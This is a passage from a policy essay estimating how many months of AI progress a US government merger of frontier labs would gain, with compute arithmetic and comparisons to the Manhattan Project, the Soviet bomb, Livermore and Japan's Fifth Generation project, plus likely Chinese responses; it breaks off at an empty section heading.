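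These figures describe who uses the chips, which matters more here than who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that took over all of those companies' chips would have about eight times OpenAI's compute, worth about 16 months. It would also take machines from search, advertising, banks, hospitals and every other cloud customer, which goes far beyond merging AI laboratories.

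A less drastic way to raise k is to stop serving the public. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and running its products. If the merged project devoted all 6.1 million H100-equivalents to research, it would have seven times OpenAI's research compute, and the gain would rise to more than 14 months. But it would lose the revenue from its products, and about a billion people would lose access to ChatGPT.

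A merger also wouldn't bring the developers' chips together in one place. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about a quarter of what the five developers used in total at the end of 2025. A training run that needed all the pooled chips would have to work across many sites or wait for a larger one to be built. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Experiments are easier to spread across sites, and they used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, so much of the pooled capacity would be useful straight away.

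The merger itself could also delay research. If research stopped for six months while the government settled contracts, moved staff and connected computer systems, the nine-month gain would shrink to about three months, or to less than one month in the case where the largest laboratory starts with 40%. Six months is a guess, and work would probably slow down rather than stop. If it continued at half speed, the same disruption would delay research by three months.

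The value of k could also change before any merger happened. Companies already pool some compute through the market. SpaceXAI, while still trading as xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If one of them ends up with much more compute than the other laboratories, a later merger would add less to what the leader already has.

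Slower growth in training compute would lengthen the lead gained from pooling. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027, and longer runs have supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute. If run lengths stopped increasing and nothing replaced them, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and the same 3.5-fold pooling would give a lead of nearly 12 months. The project would be no more capable than before, but the largest laboratory would take longer to catch up with it.

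### Better methods and diminishing returns

Nine months of compute does not equal nine months of progress, because models also improve when researchers find methods that get the same result with less computing. By one simple measure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

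More compute and better methods, multiplied together, have improved training almost 13-fold a year. At that rate, 3.5 times the compute gives a lead of only about six months, because better methods would have delivered part of that gain anyway. A six-month merger delay would cancel that lead. This correction is rough, because the 700-fold figure may not apply to today's much larger models, but it clearly lowers the estimate.

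Pooling should also speed up the search for methods, but doubling the number of researchers should less than double the pace. Extra researchers tend to try the same obvious ideas, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. Economists often assume that the pace of discovery is proportional to research input raised to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, four times the input only doubles the pace.

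Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. Cunningham and colleagues build on a growth model by the economist Charles Jones that includes both effects:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research input, A is the efficiency already achieved, λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding more researchers at once, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. A sudden increase in L speeds up discovery for a while, but the project uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace falls back to what the growth of its inputs can support.

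For a rough estimate, suppose the merger multiplies every research input by 3.5, λ is 0.5, and β has the value that fits the 700-fold improvement. The project would begin about 6 months ahead because of its larger training runs. Its lead would grow to about 8 months after a year, then approach a limit of 9 months over the following years. The lead after a year would be a little over 7 months if λ were 0.3, and 9 months if there were no diminishing returns.

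The value of λ therefore matters less than one might expect, which helps because nobody has a reliable estimate of it for frontier AI. Diminishing returns mostly affect how soon the research part of the gain arrives. They have little effect on its final size, because they would also have slowed the largest laboratory on its way to the same point.

The sum above already includes the gain from ending duplicated work, though supporters of a merger sometimes list it as an additional benefit. Counting all 6.1 million H100-equivalents as one useful stock assumes that the merged teams never run the same experiment twice. Some repetition is also worth keeping, because a second laboratory that gets a different result may have found a mistake.

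Sharing secrets would bring a separate gain, which is hard to estimate. The laboratory with the best methods would learn the least from the others. For example, if each of the other four had a trick unknown to OpenAI that cut the compute needed for training by a sixth, each trick would let the same chips do 20% more useful work. If the tricks worked together, they would double OpenAI's efficiency, which is worth a bit more than 3 months. If only two of them were really new, the gain would be under 2 months.

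Nobody outside the companies knows how many such tricks exist, but their models' performance suggests that few stay exclusive for long. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their work, and a method is easier to rediscover once somebody has shown that it works. A merger would make this sharing happen sooner, but much of it would have happened anyway.

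### When AI systems do much of the research

A merger can't create more human researchers. But once AI systems do much of the research, a project can use its chips to run AI researchers as well as experiments, and with 3.5 times the compute it can run 3.5 times as many of them. Pooling compute then speeds up research more, and losing human staff slows it less.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the use of AI agents in AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 each. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*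 listed a finding that this spending had recently been doubling about every month.

An agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's, though. Over the six months before the report, humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents did almost none of the high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall research will probably speed up by less than these numbers, since the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. Compute is another limit, and the company expects it may become more important.

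The larger question is whether recursive self-improvement could make AI progress accelerate without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so one point is slightly less than a month's progress.

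Below the threshold, each improvement in methods makes the next one take longer unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If doubling efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by about 74%, which is less than double, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 13%. If the flow increased 2.3-fold, the growth rate would rise by 15%, and a project that was ahead would also be improving faster than those behind it.

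Below the 15% threshold, pooling resources gives a one-time gain of a few months, but above it that head start could keep growing. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration tentative. They also find that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Even then, other shortages could limit the acceleration, because automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas and people to judge which results matter. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario discussed below, Dean (2025) imagines a leading company in late 2027 that uses 6% of its compute to run automated researchers and 35% for their experiments. The company could run more of them, but they would be short of chips for testing. Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best guess.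 If he is right about the balance, a merger would help mainly by providing more chips for experiments, since research labour would already be plentiful.

### What the state could add

A government could also add its own money to the resources it pools from companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what would happen if the US government combined private compute and spent as large a share of GDP on the project as the country spent on the Apollo programme at its peak. That share was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. For the Manhattan Project it was 0.4%, or about $122 billion.

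They made the estimate in two ways. First they calculated how many chips $244 billion a year would buy over three years, assuming that a fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware and that chips become 30% better value each year. A 100-day training run on those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. Then they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that one project got nearly all the American chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 operations.

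Their headline figure lies between the two, at 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. This is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and two years ahead of the trend. Berg and Ho estimate that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. But developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

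Private spending has since passed Apollo-scale funding. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimated for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or about 2% of GDP. Apollo-scale funding would add little more than a third to that. By the pooling formula, an extra third would eventually gain only about 2 months, even if every dollar bought chips that nobody would otherwise have made. In practice, some of the money would push up prices, an effect that Berg and Ho left out.

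The chips may already exist too. The five big cloud companies owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled that year. If it tripled again in 2026, those companies now have well over the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected a national project to gather by the end of 2027. Yet the largest training run Epoch AI has documented, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 400 times fewer than Berg and Ho's headline figure. Companies now disclose less, so recent runs may well be bigger than any documented. But much of the difference arises because owners divide their chips among customers, experiments and many separate models.

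A national project could now contribute more by concentrating existing compute than by adding money. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Figures for December 2025 give 3.5 times and nine months. Berg and Ho also warn that larger training runs need preparatory experiments, which take time however many chips are available. If a war over Taiwan prompted the project, Nvidia might be unable to supply it with chips.

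AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows what consolidation might look like on both sides. By the end of 2027, the leading American company in the scenario uses up to 20% of the world's AI compute. In one of the two endings, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to give that company most of its American competitors' chips, which raises its share to 50%. This makes k equal to 2.5, as in the less favourable of the two examples at the start, and the gain is about 7 months.

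China's increase comes instead mostly from reassigning chips that had been doing other work. Dean assumes that China's share of the world's compute stays at around 12%, but that the part devoted to AGI grows from 2–3% of the world total to nearly the whole 12% as the state combines it into one effort. A more recent forecast focused on Europe, also called *Compute Forecast*, gives 11% as a plausible Chinese share for 2026.

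Based on these compute shares alone, an unmerged American leader with 20% would be less than 4 months ahead of a unified Chinese project, while a merged American project with 50% would be between 10 and 11 months ahead. American consolidation therefore looks more valuable if China is going to consolidate anyway. The scenario assumes that China does, and that both governments can use the chips they take over for research without much difficulty.

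Dean's forecast of private spending was too low. He expected worldwide spending on AI data centres to be about $600 billion in 2026, but in May Epoch AI expected the total to approach $1 trillion a year. He predicted that the leading company would spend $30–40 billion on compute, whereas OpenAI has committed about $50 billion.

### What a merger could lose

The calculations so far assume that a merged organisation would work as well as the best of its parts, but it could easily work worse. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, promotion, code, data and which failed training run to investigate first. With five companies, the best-run one determines how fast the others must move to avoid losing customers and staff. A single project has one set of managers, and nobody knows in advance whether they will be as good as that company's. Forethought reached no firm view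 on whether bureaucracy and reduced innovation would outweigh the extra compute.

Security requirements would also slow the project down. American top-secret clearances have often taken more than six months, and many of the people the project would need are foreign. In 2024, the think tank MacroPolo reported that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 were originally from China, slightly more than were from the United States. Excluding them would deprive the project of a large part of its research staff, while clearing them quickly would weaken the security that was one of the reasons for merging.

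OpenAI's figures from last summer are a rare measurement of how tighter security affects daily work. In August, the company began requiring researchers to run Astra, its newest model, only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers switched to other models, and this offset about 85% of the drop. The figures measure chip use rather than discoveries, and one week of data is weak evidence of how people would adapt over a year. Still, if a national project put every model under the same restrictions, its researchers would have no unrestricted models to switch to.

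Some researchers would leave even if they could get clearance. If a fifth of the staff left and λ were 0.5, research would slow by about 11%, assuming those who left were average researchers. The slowdown could be larger, because the people with the best offers elsewhere would find it easiest to leave. Both the number who would leave and the effect on research are guesses, and the effect should shrink as AI agents take on more of the work.

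The loss of independent ideas could matter more. Suppose five laboratories each pursue a different approach with a 20% chance of producing a major advance within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A merged project that concentrated its chips on the two most promising approaches would have a 36% chance. It could fund all five, but each would get a smaller share of the pooled chips, and the project's leaders would have to keep funding teams they expected to fail.

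Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how much one approach can speed up progress. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this method. A single national project that already had the idea would have shared it with all its researchers immediately, but one whose leaders preferred to make ordinary models larger might have found it much later. The US government faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and set up a second laboratory in 1952 partly to avoid depending on one group's judgement.

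Managers could recreate some of the competition between companies by setting internal teams against each other, which Forethought expects might happen anyway. But companies are judged by customers and investors who don't share a chain of command. Within a single project, a losing team still has the same employer, and the people who judge the contest may also have chosen the original plan.

Competition also helps to pay for the chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and income like this lets a laboratory rent more compute. A secret project with no products would depend on Congress for funding. If its compute grew threefold a year, while an independent OpenAI's would have grown fivefold, the project would lose its one-time 3.5-fold gain from pooling in about two and a half years and fall further behind each year after that.

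The table adds up the terms that can be expressed in months, counting both compute and better methods. The favourable case assumes the project stops serving customers.

| Term | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | +4.8 (k = 2.8) | +5.9 (k = 3.5) | +9.2 (k = 7) | Estimates based largely on company disclosures and past trends |
| Methods the largest laboratory lacks | 0 | +1.7 | +3.4 | Guess |
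| Time lost in the merger | −12 | −6 | −3 | Guess |
| Net gain in months | −7.2 | +1.6 | +9.6 | |

In the middle case, pooled experiments could add another 3 or 4 months over the following years. Departing staff, abandoned ideas and slower decisions would reduce that gain by an amount nobody has measured. The compute estimates differ by less than 5 months between the first column and the last, while the guesses about the merger differ by 9 months. Better data on chips would therefore do little to settle whether a merger is worthwhile, which depends much more on how quickly a government could get several rival laboratories working together.

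## What earlier state crash projects did to speed and to rivals

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project gives some idea of how long it takes a government to get rival laboratories working together. President Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that a bomb was conceivable and that Germany was probably working on one. For two years the research had little money and no deadline. Roosevelt approved a full effort in January 1942, but *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes the next eight months as difficult. The army took over construction, but the first officer in charge delayed buying the main production site in Tennessee, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between officers and scientists. On 17 September the army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen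 the Pentagon's construction, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and obtained a higher priority for materials.

Research continued through the confusion. Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley was making samples of enriched uranium by March 1942, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December. The confusion therefore probably delayed the work less than a six-month halt would have. But the teams were mostly university groups that needed federal money. They had no shareholders, and they did not have to keep a service running for a billion users during the reorganisation, as a large AI company might.

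The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, 34 months after Groves took command, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief organiser of wartime science, had told the president a bomb was possible in 1944. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves recruited that autumn, thought nobody could mass-produce plutonium before 1945 and that even 1945 was unlikely. The project finished a year later than Bush's estimate and about as early as DuPont had thought possible.

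Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into building and running factories. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the peak workforce at 125,310, in June 1944. So many workers quit or were fired that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. A fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, left every month. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the money of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84% of that, while Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, accounted for 4%. The whole project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and about a third of what it spent on tanks.

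Groves concentrated authority, uranium and priority access to scarce materials much more than he concentrated people. The project ran several hundred sites, including universities and company plants, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1945 Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents and Los Alamos had 6,000, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. Kuiken was therefore partly right to describe the project as contracts with industry. But the contractors all answered to Groves and did not compete to sell bombs.

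The project also pursued several methods at once. In May 1942 its scientific leaders could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped the centrifuge and gave gaseous diffusion a lower priority than the other two methods. Within weeks, a review committee moved gaseous diffusion to the top of the list. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through three kinds of plant, one of which used thermal diffusion, a fifth method that the project added later. The centrifuge, which nobody could run reliably in 1942, is now the standard technology for enriching uranium.

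A single project can therefore avoid relying entirely on its managers' favourite idea, at least when money is no obstacle. Gosling describes keen competition among the institutions before the November decision, so the project also kept some of the rivalry that a merger is supposed to end.

Most of the science behind the atomic bomb predated the three-year sprint to build it. The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb resulted from decades of government-supported basic research and open exchange with allies, especially Britain. German chemists had published the discovery of fission before the war, and British calculations helped persuade Washington that a bomb was practical. Groves organised the last and most expensive stage, when the main problem was making enough uranium and plutonium. His success is good evidence that central command can speed up construction, but much weaker evidence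 that it produces new ideas faster.

### A race with a rival that had stopped

Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, two months before the US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District. German officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Some German research continued, but Gosling writes that Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start.

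The Americans did not know this, and their fears lasted until 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the physicists were right to push for a crash programme in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, because wrongly assuming that Hitler had no bomb project would have been disastrous. But the same reasoning can justify a race against almost any capable enemy, and this one went on for two years without a serious competitor.

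In November 1944, the Alsos mission captured German papers in Strasbourg showing that there would be no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience once this was clear. Monthly accounts from an official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, show that the Manhattan Project spent another $485 million from December 1944 to July 1945, or 28% of its total spending through July 1945.

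Other motives had replaced the original one. The Diff's *Longreads open thread 145*, summarising a history by the engineering writer Brian Potter, mentions the wish to end the war with Japan and the fear of having wasted an unprecedented sum on a weapon that contributed nothing. A national AI project started out of fear of China might be just as hard to stop if that fear turned out to be mistaken.

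### The Soviet response

American secrecy kept the Manhattan Project hidden from Germany. When Allied officers told captured German physicists about Hiroshima in August 1945, several of them at first refused to believe it. The Soviet Union, an ally, knew much more. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. By then Soviet intelligence had also obtained British documents on the subject. Stalin's government set up a laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1943, but it stayed small and short of uranium until the war ended.

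The most valuable information came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it. A young American physicist, Theodore Hall, had independently passed on information about the same design, so Moscow could compare the two accounts. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rougher sketches. Historians identified a fourth spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

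Groves had tried to limit such losses by telling workers only what they needed for their own jobs. Most people at Oak Ridge didn't know they were working on a bomb. But at Los Alamos the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss their problems freely, because the design depended on it. This helped them solve problems faster, but it also helped Fuchs spy. A merged AI project would face the same choice, since pooling researchers helps only if they share their methods. The blog essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* argues that an AI project would need better security than Groves achieved.

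On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee to build an atomic bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge. The committee could demand whatever it needed, including prison labour, from an economy that the war had wrecked. Wellerstein cites an estimate that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, roughly as many as on the American one. Kurchatov started his first reactor in December 1946. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb that the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki.

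Soviet designers already had ideas for a lighter, more powerful bomb, which they tested in 1951, but Beria wanted the American design because he knew it would work. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, espionage saved two or three years. The Soviet Union still needed four years with the plans in hand, because espionage could not supply uranium or factories.

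Many American officials expected the nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore, but it found ore at home and in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, were much closer in 1944, warning that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

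The Soviet case is the clearest example of one national project provoking another, but it was the bomb itself that triggered the response. Stalin's scientists knew about the American project while their own work was still modest in scale, and that work became the country's top priority only after Hiroshima. A looser American programme that produced the same weapon would probably have provoked the same response. How the Americans organised the work mattered less, although it put most of what the spies wanted at one site.

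Four years of nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage either. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when the Americans had about 50 bombs, and kept it up for almost 11 months. Supporters of an AI project could reply that superintelligence would be far more useful than a small stock of bombs and would improve much faster. They may be right, but they would need evidence other than the nuclear monopoly.

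### One weapons laboratory or two

In January 1950, after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered continued work on the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was working on it too slowly and campaigned for a second laboratory. Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, supported him. They argued that competition would produce more ideas and that the country should not depend on one group of designers, who might be wrong or complacent.

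Los Alamos and most of the government's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a second laboratory. They argued that the country had few experienced weapon designers and that a new laboratory would take some of them away just when they were needed for the hydrogen bomb. They thought Los Alamos could expand if necessary. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from Groves, also resisted. It gave way in 1952, after the air force had shown interest in setting up its own laboratory. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September, with 30-year-old Herbert York as its director.

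Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, less than three years after Truman's order and two months after Livermore opened. Teller had feared that Los Alamos alone would not reach this goal. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing failures, and the first was so weak that it left part of its test tower standing.

Competition between Livermore and Los Alamos brought benefits later. In 1956 Livermore offered the navy a much smaller thermonuclear warhead for its planned Polaris submarine missile, and Los Alamos, which had been more cautious, soon made a bolder offer of its own. Livermore won the job, and its warhead went to sea in 1960. Livermore had moved faster, but its warhead had a serious fault. By the mid-1960s, corrosion in a safety device might have prevented many of the warheads from exploding.

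The second laboratory, Livermore, became more useful as a check on the first, Los Alamos. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, each laboratory reviewed the other's judgements about whether old weapons still worked. A government task force recommended in 1995 that Livermore give up most of its weapons work to save money, but President Clinton kept both laboratories. The Soviet Union had also seen value in a second weapons laboratory, and founded one in the Urals in 1955. Critics said that two laboratories also meant two organisations lobbying for new weapons, whether or not the country needed them.

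The value of the second laboratory is uncertain, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with only one. The record suggests that a single team can reach an agreed goal faster, while a second team is better at finding goals and mistakes the first has missed. AI researchers still have many such goals and mistakes to find. A government could copy the arrangement by merging the companies into two teams, but this would gain less time than merging them into one. If two teams split the five largest American developers' compute equally, each would have 1.75 times as much as OpenAI. By the compute formula, pooling would then gain about four months, instead of nine with a single team.

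### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest earlier example of a central state institute for AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plans to foreign researchers in Tokyo in October 1981 and opened the institute in April 1982. Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, initially lent it about 40 researchers. The companies kept their own laboratories and most of their staff, so the ministry concentrated one line of research rather than the country's whole computer industry.

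The researchers wanted to build computers that reasoned by logic. Programmers would write facts and rules, and many processors working at once would draw conclusions from them. The ministry hoped that such machines would eventually translate languages, understand speech and give expert advice. Over the next decade it spent just over 50 billion yen, or about $400 million.

By 1992 the institute had built working machines with as many as 512 processors and an operating system for them. But it had not produced the promised translation and advisory systems, and hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. Ordinary chips had improved so quickly that standard computers could do much of the same work for less. The ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project did train a generation of Japanese researchers in parallel computing.

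The Japanese institute committed itself in 1982 to a style of AI that never became the main route to progress. Groves had guarded against such a mistake by funding several methods, and he could check each one by measuring how much uranium or plutonium it produced. The Japanese researchers could measure their machines' speed but had no simple way to tell whether faster logic was bringing them closer to intelligence.

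The project's effect abroad was greatest before anyone knew whether it would work. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, that Japan might take over the computer industry. The warning was easy to believe because Japanese companies were already beating American ones in memory chips. Western governments and companies started four large programmes within about two years of the institute's opening.

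| Response | Money | What it paid for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US, 1983) | About $1 billion over ten years | Military research on a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and battle-planning software | Better parallel computers and useful research, but no general machine intelligence |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC (US, 1983) | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from member companies | A joint laboratory in Texas for computer and chip companies | Some technology for its members, who voted to dissolve it in 2000 |
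| Alvey programme (UK, 1983) | About £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Joint projects between companies and universities | Closer research ties, but no revival of the British computer industry |
| ESPRIT (European Community, 1984) | About 1.5 billion ecus in its first phase, half of it public | Joint projects between companies and universities in different countries | Partnerships and common standards; the programme ran until 1998 |

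The American military programme alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had helped prompt it. Britain's programme did not save ICL, the country's largest computer maker. Fujitsu, which took part in the Japanese project, bought 80% of ICL in 1990.

Japan was only one cause of this spending. Officials at the Pentagon's research agency already wanted more money for computing, and the Japanese threat helped them get it from Congress. European officials had begun planning ESPRIT before the institute opened. But the threat did persuade some competitors to work together. American companies formed MCC despite worries about antitrust law, and in 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research.

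These governments and companies responded to a small central institute with larger coordinated programmes rather than mergers, and most of the participants remained competitors. They were responding to an ally that wanted to sell computers. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have stronger reasons to react and might go beyond research grants.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

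When American officials talk about a national AI effort, they compare it to the Manhattan Project and rarely mention the Fifth Generation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility, whether a president or a chief executive. But a president who orders a nuclear strike kills people directly, while a company that releases a model may cause harm later, through strangers who misuse it. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with such dangers, whereas people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually want the government to hurry.

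Groves also knew what he was trying to make. In November 1941 a scientific committee could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but a test would show whether it worked. AGI has no equivalent of the July 1945 test, so a project told to build it could declare success early or keep going indefinitely. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* adds that AI developers, unlike the bomb's builders, mostly refine known methods with better data and more chips, which it thinks calls for a network of companies more than for secluded scientists. It also says that both efforts need huge infrastructure, and the bomb's budget supports that comparison.

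The economic difference may be larger still. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that AI depends on private fortunes, risky debt and financial engineering. He repeats a colleague's observation that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Atomic bombs had no commercial market, so Groves took over very little that customers wanted. A government that merged the AI companies would have to decide what happened to their products, lenders and shareholders, and so would a government that wanted to stop the work.

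In a Financial Times column republished in Arabic by Al Bayan, Tooze describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of companies that ran search engines and sold advertising. An article in Mint similarly calls the two undertakings polar opposites, because the federal government started and supervised the bomb project and understood the technology. With AI, Washington would have to take over research from companies that know far more about it than most officials do. Roosevelt's task was much easier because his government was the only customer and the country was at war.

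Tooze also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The threat to civilisation came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, when the United States already had rules and institutions for handling nuclear weapons. If AI is as dangerous as some of its developers say, a crash project might reach the equivalent of the hydrogen bomb without time to develop similar rules and institutions.

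Theft would also matter more in an AI race than it did in the nuclear one. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, notes that inspectors can track nuclear materials, whereas anyone with access can copy and adapt an AI model. Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors before it could use the design. A country that stole a frontier model would need only suitable chips to run it.

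## How a rival responds: speeding up, copying and stealing

The estimates of what a merger would gain assume that China carries on as before, which it probably would not. It could merge its own developers, learn more from American models or steal their weights. Each response would shorten the American lead by months without China attacking anyone.

### Would an American project start a Chinese one?

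Suppose Washington moved its best researchers to a guarded site and gave them most of the country's frontier compute. Officials in Beijing could not tell from outside whether Washington wanted to keep AI safe or to dominate China, because both aims call for the same chips, guards and secrecy. If they wrongly assumed good intentions, China might lose its nuclear deterrent, whereas wrongly assuming bad intentions would waste a lot of money. The second mistake is much less serious, so the security dilemma pushes Beijing towards a project of its own.

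Forethought points out that China might also centralise more quickly and efficiently than the United States, in which case the American merger would shorten the lead it was meant to extend. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought paper with Tom Davidson, argued in replies to readers that a merger would alarm Beijing even if American models were no better than before, because it would suggest that Washington sees AGI as the one thing that matters and intends to dominate. Chinese leaders would see several famous companies merge long before the merger produced anything, whereas Stalin reacted mainly to the bomb.

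Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China looking for evidence on this. He reported considerable competence but little money or political will for AGI. Most people he asked did not know what might change that. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would change it fastest, especially if its stated goal was dominance. Todd concluded that a country in the lead should keep quiet and hope its rival stays relaxed, or at least combine a national project with much stricter export controls.

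One suggestion from two weeks of private conversations is weak evidence. By contrast, the American physicist Steve Hsu reported after visiting Beijing in 2024 that the investors and technologists he met were quietly confident that China would not fall far behind. He also heard of national plans to build data centres, power them and make the chips for them. If he is right, the Chinese government was already preparing for a long contest without an American project to provoke it.

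The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, accepts that the United States would probably win if no other country were racing, but asks what it would do next. Once an American AGI existed, other governments would know AGI was possible and could borrow, steal or imitate the methods. China might declare a national emergency and catch up within a year or two. Unless Washington had a plan for that period and was willing to carry it out, it would have created the race it feared and gained only a short head start. This argument is weaker if recursive self-improvement is fast.

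Talk of a national project does not seem to have provoked China, which still had no known centralised project in December 2026, two years after the Commission called for a race to AGI. China's leaders may have discounted the talk because no merger followed, but they would find an actual merger much harder to ignore.

### Is China already racing?

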